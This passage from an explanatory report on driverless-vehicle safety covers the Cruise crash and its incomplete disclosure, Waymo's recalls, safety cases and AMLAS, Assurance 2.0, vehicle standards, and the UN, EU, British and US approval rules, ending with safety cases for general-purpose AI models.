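A repair can also cause new failures. The school bus fault came from a change that was presumably meant as an improvement. Several of Waymo's repairs changed the priorities between goals, and engineers can probably inspect such a change more easily than a retrained detector. But a priority that is right near a school bus may be wrong when an ambulance is behind the car, so it needs testing in both situations.

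### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

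Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane is a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition after a light side impact, but there was a person under the car, so the only safe response was to stay still. A human driver would have known that something had happened in front and got out to look.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, found that the staff had tried to play the full video but had not mentioned the dragging. It also found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left it out too. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later paid NHTSA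 $1.5 million over the incomplete reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

Cruise made the technical repair comparatively quickly, recalling 950 cars in November to change how they respond after a crash. It estimated that the old software might have caused a similarly dangerous collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so it could not have shown by driving that the repair worked. People outside the company had to rely on its account of the cause and the fix, although it had just given them an incomplete account of the crash.

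Cruise never restored its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. General Motors cited cost and growing competition, so the crash alone did not end Cruise. But Cruise had lost the permits it needed to compete because its disclosure of the crash was incomplete. In Leveson's theory of control, a regulator is one of the controllers and needs accurate feedback. Cruise's software failed to track a pedestrian under the car, and its staff then did not tell the regulator that she had been there.

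### Judging the operators by the four potentials

Waymo is strongest at responding, one of Hollnagel's four potentials (the others are monitoring, anticipating and learning). It restricted its cars on the day of the April flood and took them off freeways a day after the May events. The exception is the school bus case, in which Waymo took 44 days from the first known event to start the rollout and kept its cars driving at school hours throughout. A full suspension at those hours would have removed eight hours of service a day. Keeping cars off streets with scheduled bus stops would have removed much less service, although it would have missed some late buses.

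Waymo's monitoring is good but has gaps. Its staff found the first school bus event themselves, and an increase in the rate of such events led them to the cause. Outsiders supplied much of the later evidence, including the Austin videos and footage of the car that tried to pass the police. An operator that wants to know how often its cars break the law around school buses should ask for the bus cameras' data before lawyers get involved.

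Anticipation looks weakest, as it did in the San Francisco power cut. School buses run on timetables, and road authorities plan many lane closures in advance. Analysts applying STPA to the August release might have asked when clearing the way for a priority vehicle would be unsafe, and a stopped school bus is an obvious answer. This is easy to say in hindsight, and nobody knows how many other dangers Waymo anticipated and removed before they reached the road.

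The record on learning from failures is mixed. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth, after earlier recalls for problems that included collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. The two recalls in November bring the total to eight. A high number of recalls is not necessarily a bad sign, because a company that looks harder for failures finds more of them. Sriram and Shepardson (2025) note in *US probes Alphabet unit Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety* that NHTSA closed an earlier 14-month investigation after two recalls, which apparently satisfied the agency.

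Similar mistakes in different recalls are more worrying. In autumn 2025, Waymo's software prioritized clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. The following spring, it prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone. Repairing each case separately is a narrow way to learn. A broader response to the first recall would have been to search for every rule that can override a reason to stop and test each one before the next release.

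Dietterich, following Woods, describes a resilient system as "poised to adapt". He suggests that developers keep the whole design process on standby, so that they can go back to an earlier decision and change it when a new hazard appears. Waymo can do this quickly, since it wrote and released the school bus fix outside its normal schedule. It then has difficulty deciding how much evidence it needs before the cars return to the place where they failed.

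## What must a safety case show, and what do regulators ask for?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company returning its cars to freeways after a repair could write one to explain why nine days of evidence are enough, which would let outsiders check the reasoning. European and UN road rules now require something similar before a driverless car goes on sale. US federal law has no such requirement and no standard for driving software.

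### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

A short safety case for the pedestrian detector in the emergency brake described earlier might look like this:

- Main claim: on town roads by day, at up to 50 km/h, the detector reports pedestrians in the car's path early enough for the car to stop.
- Supporting claim 1: the car can stop if the detector reports a pedestrian in at least three pictures while the pedestrian is between 40 and 30 metres away. Evidence: braking tests on a wet road.
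- Supporting claim 2: the detector does this for the people in the tests. Evidence: 3,000 staged crossings, each by a different person, with no late report.
- Supporting claim 3: the people and conditions in the tests resemble those in town traffic. Evidence: a comparison with traffic surveys.
- Assumption: the camera is clean and correctly aligned.
- Doubt: only five of the 3,000 people used a wheelchair.

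The argument is the reasoning that leads from the supporting claims to the main one. By the 3/t rule, the crossings show with 95% confidence that the detector is late for fewer than one person in 1,000, but only for people like those in the tests. The main claim therefore depends heavily on the third claim, which has the weakest evidence. The assumption also matters, because if a garage misaligns the camera when it replaces the windscreen, the evidence no longer supports the main claim. Someone therefore has to be responsible for checking the alignment. A full case would have another branch on needless braking.

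### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to help engineers build safety cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages, each with a template argument that developers fill in while they build the component. The paper's worked example is a stop-sign detector, but most of it also applies to a pedestrian detector.

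In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the vehicle needs from the detector. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a correct detection in 95% of pictures in which a sign is within 80 metres. To derive such a figure, engineers first judge how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then allow for the number of signs the car meets and its braking distance, both of which they can measure, and for the number of pictures it takes of each sign.

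A detector can also have a serious fault and still meet a requirement to detect pedestrians in 95% of pictures. A camera that takes ten pictures a second, on a car travelling at 50 km/h, takes about seven pictures of a pedestrian between 40 and 30 metres away. If the detector misses pedestrians in 5% of pictures at random, it will report only about six pedestrians in a million fewer than three times. If it misses the same 5% of people in every picture, it will fail for one pedestrian in 20. Both detectors meet the requirement, so for pedestrians it is safer to write the requirement per person.

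The next stage turns these needs into measures that developers can test. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, makes fewer false detections and places its boxes more accurately. Because it combines these, a detector that misses more people can have the same score as one that causes more needless braking. Developers therefore have to use expert reviews or simulation to show separately that 0.90 is enough.

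The score must also hold across listed variations in rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. For pedestrians, three postures could replace damage: standing, sitting in a wheelchair and lying down. The six features then have 1,728 combinations. To show that the detector misses fewer than 5% of people in each combination, developers would need to test it on 60 pictures of each without a miss, or more than 100,000 pictures in total. Some combinations never occur, which reduces the number of pictures needed. But experts choose the features, and if the colour of people's coats also mattered, no amount of testing on these six would reveal it.

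Under AMLAS, developers assess whether their pictures are relevant, accurately labelled, balanced between types of object and complete enough to cover the listed conditions. In the worked example, the car will drive in Britain, but the pictures were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use and argue that the cameras are comparable. They have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Someone has to judge whether the synthetic rain affects the network as real rain does.

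The example also shows how developers can satisfy a requirement without solving the underlying problem. The developers had too few pictures of some wildlife warning signs, so they balanced the data by merging these signs into one class. This is probably harmless for deer and toad signs. But if developers merged wheelchair users, people on crutches and people pushing prams into "other pedestrians", the data would look just as balanced, and perhaps nobody would notice that it contained hardly any wheelchair users.

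During training, developers log their choices and the reasons for them. In the example, they start from a network that an autonomous truck had used, because they believe the two vehicles encounter similar things. They train many candidates, test them on held-out data and choose one with a good trade-off between misses and false detections. The log is evidence that they considered alternatives, but not that the truck's network was a good starting point. The right trade-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to brake when no one is there.

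Verification needs new data and people who did not develop the network. If developers choose the best of 50 candidates on one set of pictures, part of the winner's lead is luck, and testing on new pictures removes that part. The verification team seeks out difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. It can also add artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, which in the example happens at a fog level of 0.5 on the test's own scale. To use that result, the team has to decide what thickness of real fog would have the same effect.

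Finally, developers install the network in the vehicle and check that it still works. The car's computer may store each weight less precisely than the training computers did, so developers repeat the verification tests on the actual hardware. They also record the assumptions that the car or its operator must monitor in service. This stage has already proved useful in medicine, where staff found a hazard that the original analysis had missed. A system in use to help diagnose prostate cancer could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The safety team then reopened the first stage.

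### Trials of AMLAS

Teams have tried AMLAS on software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a wildfire alert system and an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. In the sepsis project, the early stages were the hardest, because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe. The wildfire team published a complete argument built around two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm. Borg and colleagues, who worked on the braking system, stressed the importance of repeating stages as they learned more.

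The brake project is the best test of whether people outside the York group can use AMLAS, since members of the group took part in the other two projects. But Borg and colleagues tested their brake only in a simulator. These trials show that teams can produce an AMLAS safety case and that doing so makes them discuss hazards. None compared the resulting systems with systems built without AMLAS, so it is unknown whether the method prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues also list basic open questions, including how to set precise measures for the requirements and how to justify the data from a safety perspective.

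A larger gap is that AMLAS assumes an earlier analysis of the whole vehicle found the right safety requirements. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that did not match its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not cover all the hazards, and their main example is the 737 MAX. Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers must combine AMLAS with guidance that covers the whole system, such as York's companion method for autonomous systems or the road vehicle standard ISO 21448.

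### Confirmation bias and late arguments

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson made this objection in a 2011 paper on safety cases and recommended that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The risk of this bias is greatest when the company has already built the product, because acting on a doubt then costs money and delays the launch.

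The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the British military's Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had written the safety case only a few years earlier, for a design from the 1960s. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of the people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise, and it may have done harm by giving the impression that someone had checked the aircraft's safety.

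Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of the structured safety case. The people writing a case must record each doubt that could undermine a claim. They must then refute it with evidence, change the design, narrow the claim or explain why they accept the remaining risk. The case is finished only when no known doubt is serious enough to change the decision.

Assurance 2.0 also involves judging how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The detector's tests included five wheelchair users. If the detector were late for 10% of wheelchair users, it would still pass a test with five of them 59% of the time, so passing is weak evidence. It would pass a test with 60 of them only 0.2% of the time. If a reviewer initially thinks the detector is equally likely to be good or bad for wheelchair users, passing the small test lowers the chance that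 it is bad from 50% to about 37%, while passing the larger one lowers it to about 0.2%.

This works well against confirmation bias, provided that people outside the project help list the doubts. It still misses doubts that nobody thinks of, and there may be many of these with a learned detector. Starting the argument before anyone settles the design addresses the separate problem of writing it too late. AMLAS supports this because its stages run alongside development.

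Aviation's excellent safety record is weak evidence for safety cases, although their defenders sometimes cite it. The record supports careful engineering in general, but aircraft software developers have mostly had to meet a fixed list of objectives, not write an explicit argument.

### What the standards add

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a detector misses a fallen pedestrian. It also covers hazards from foreseeable misuse. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous situations safe and to find as many of the unknown ones as they can.

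Statisticians can roughly estimate how often unknown hazards will turn up, even though nobody can count those hazards directly. Suppose a company's fleet has recorded 50,000 near misses and staff have sorted them into types. If 40 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is about 40 in 50,000, or 0.08%. This method works only while the traffic, cars and software stay much the same, so the company would have to start again in a new city.

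ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Like AMLAS, it covers requirements, data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full international standard.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It has long lists of topics to consider, from missed detections to maintenance, and a developer who leaves one out may have to explain why. The lists help developers avoid overlooking topics, but a team in a hurry can treat them as a box-ticking exercise, as Nimrod's engineers did. The standard also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators. It does not set an acceptable crash rate or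 specify how to build the software.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Who decides, and who checks afterwards

| Rules | Who decides before use | What happens afterwards | Does anyone examine the capacity to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European and US aviation | The aviation authority | Manufacturers and airlines report failures and incidents | Yes, through their safety management systems |
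| UN regulation on automated driving (not yet in force) | A national approval authority | The manufacturer monitors and reports | Partly, through audits of its safety management |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | A national approval authority | The manufacturer reports data from use | Partly, in the same way |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (not yet fully in effect) | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses the operator | The government monitors safety, and inspectors investigate incidents | Yes, in principle, through the operator's licence |
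| US federal road rules | The manufacturer | Companies report crashes, and the regulator investigates | No, though some states do |

An aviation authority must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, so nobody can get a learned component approved on its own.

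Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has yet published guidance that provides a general route for approving learned software in the most critical functions. EASA's guidance on "learning assurance" covers data, training and verification in roughly the same order as AMLAS. The 2024 edition deals with AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more independent AI for later. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap is less detailed. It distinguishes software that stops learning before it enters service from software that keeps learning in use. The FAA plans to start with low-risk applications.

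Aviation has stricter rules for organisations than road transport does. Airlines must have a safety management system, which includes finding hazards, monitoring whether controls work and planning for emergencies. Authorities inspect this system. These requirements resemble Hollnagel's four potentials, but an inspector may see a good plan without learning whether staff could carry it out in difficult conditions.

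### The UN regulation and the European Union

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. A "global technical regulation" also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The formal notice of Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect only at the end of January 2027, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

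The rules require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, calls the "center of gravity". Manufacturers must also describe the operational design domain, show that their simulations are credible, run an audited safety management system and install a data recorder. After release, they must monitor their vehicles and report safety-relevant events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria.

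The US car industry supported the vote but disliked this approach. The rules require software to drive as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objects that nobody can yet measure this. It also argues that checking a manufacturer's internal processes does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, and that the result depends on who does the checking. Both criticisms are largely right, as the judgements in AMLAS show. But the Alliance's alternative, measurable performance in defined scenarios, would cover only the scenarios that someone has defined. A sensible regulator would want both process checks and scenario tests, including some tests that the manufacturer has not seen in advance.

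Approval authorities also need guidance on how to judge a safety case, or the same evidence may pass in one country and fail in another. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the forum may adopt such guidance in March 2027, by which time Regulation 185 could already be in force.

The adopted rules seem weakest on failures that affect a whole fleet. At a meeting in October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for such failures, and Britain suggested considering requirements for how a car must respond when expected remote support doesn't arrive (GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers). Incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan had shown the need for both measures. Japan asked for a review of end-to-end driving software because its opacity makes it hard to reproduce failures and find their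 causes.

The European Union already approves driverless vehicles under its own 2022 rules, but generally allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each type a year. In March 2026 it began to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has more concrete tests than the UN rules. For example, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" placed on a ramp or behind a curve. This object represents the smallest vulnerable person the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A manufacturer could therefore choose an object that its detector handles well, unless the approval authority asks whether a toddler sitting on the ground would be smaller.

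The same regulation requires an operating manual that assigns safety roles and includes strategies for unexpected incidents. This requirement is a modest start on examining the capacity to respond, though a manual cannot show how many staff will be on duty.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's 2024 law on self-driving vehicles regulates the vehicle and the service separately. The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The safety principles behind this decision must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems.

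Of the road rules compared here, this one recognises resilience most clearly in law. Under such a licence, a regulator could ask an operator how many cars its staff can help at once and what would happen in a city-wide power cut. Whether it will ask depends on details the government has not finished. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a 2026 law firm article, lists secondary legislation, guidance and approval processes among the work still to do.

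### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks compliance afterwards. These standards must be specific and objective, which suits parts such as brakes and mirrors, but none of them tests whether software can recognise a pedestrian.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, driverless cars that have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the cars met all applicable standards. The agency opened an audit, AQ26002, the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles and says it concerns the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification. One question is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not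 apply to a car without manual controls.

Tesla may have a reasonable argument for some of them, since a rule about the position of a brake pedal makes little sense for a car that nobody can brake by foot. NHTSA is itself working on eight changes to its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but says the existing ones apply until it finishes. The audit's stated scope does not include the driving software, so its findings on Tesla's certification would not show how well the cars drive.

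NHTSA can still act if the software proves dangerous, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. It relies heavily on crash reports, which can arrive late. In October 2025, NHTSA told Tesla that many of its reports were submitted several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Prompt reports matter more when a regulator does not approve the software beforehand.

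Federal rules do not cover whether a company has enough remote agents or can withdraw its fleet in an emergency. States can fill part of this gap, and California does so through its permits and by requiring companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency responders, and is collecting comments until at least July 2027. The UN rules will not change US law by themselves, and Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt their text.

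Self-certification lets companies introduce new designs quickly, and Waymo's record shows that a company can reduce injuries under such a system. But that record came only after its cars had driven millions of miles among people who had not agreed to the test. Prior approval could have made the company explain beforehand what its cars would do at a stopped school bus, though the driving would still have been necessary.

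### Models without an operational design domain

A safety case depends on knowing where a system will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps in conventional safety engineering. The first five concern the system's surroundings, its job, the hazards, the safety requirements and whether those requirements cover the hazards. In the last three, engineers specify the design, verify it and complete the safety case. Learned components make it hard to specify and verify the design. General-purpose models also undermine the first five steps, because their developers do not know what customers will use them for.

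The hazard posed by a general-purpose language model's error depends on how the model is used. If it confuses two drugs, a pharmacy student may lose a point on a quiz or a patient may die. Nobody could describe the environment for such a model or derive a requirement from it, so the AMLAS process would stop at its first stage. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for conventional networks trained on labelled examples, not for large language models.

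The usual approach is to write a separate safety case for each application of a general model. A hospital that uses the model only to flag possible drug interactions, with a pharmacist checking every prescription, can name the hazards and test the whole arrangement. Even a vision-language-action model that began as a general model has an operational design domain when it is used in a driverless taxi. Verification remains difficult, but engineers know what they need to verify and may be able to add guards.

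Some AI safety researchers have proposed a different kind of safety case, based on the argument that a model is not capable of causing a certain kind of serious harm in any realistic setting. This argument does not require an operational design domain. It can be convincing for a weak model, but it fails once a model becomes capable of the harm, and tests may underestimate what users can get a model to do. It also does little to rule out ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two drugs, which a weak model may make more often.

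Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024 that the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments relied on weak evidence, such as testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The usual remedy was to adjust the same model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They were more positive about "guaranteed safe" AI, a research programme that combines a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. But it explicitly covers only three of their eight steps and omits hazard analysis and the check on requirements, where aviation's failures have occurred.

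Developers of general-purpose models can still supply evidence that application developers need, such as error rates on defined tasks and known weaknesses. They also need to give notice before they change a model, because if a hospital's supplier replaces the model overnight, the hospital's tests will have been run on software it no longer uses.
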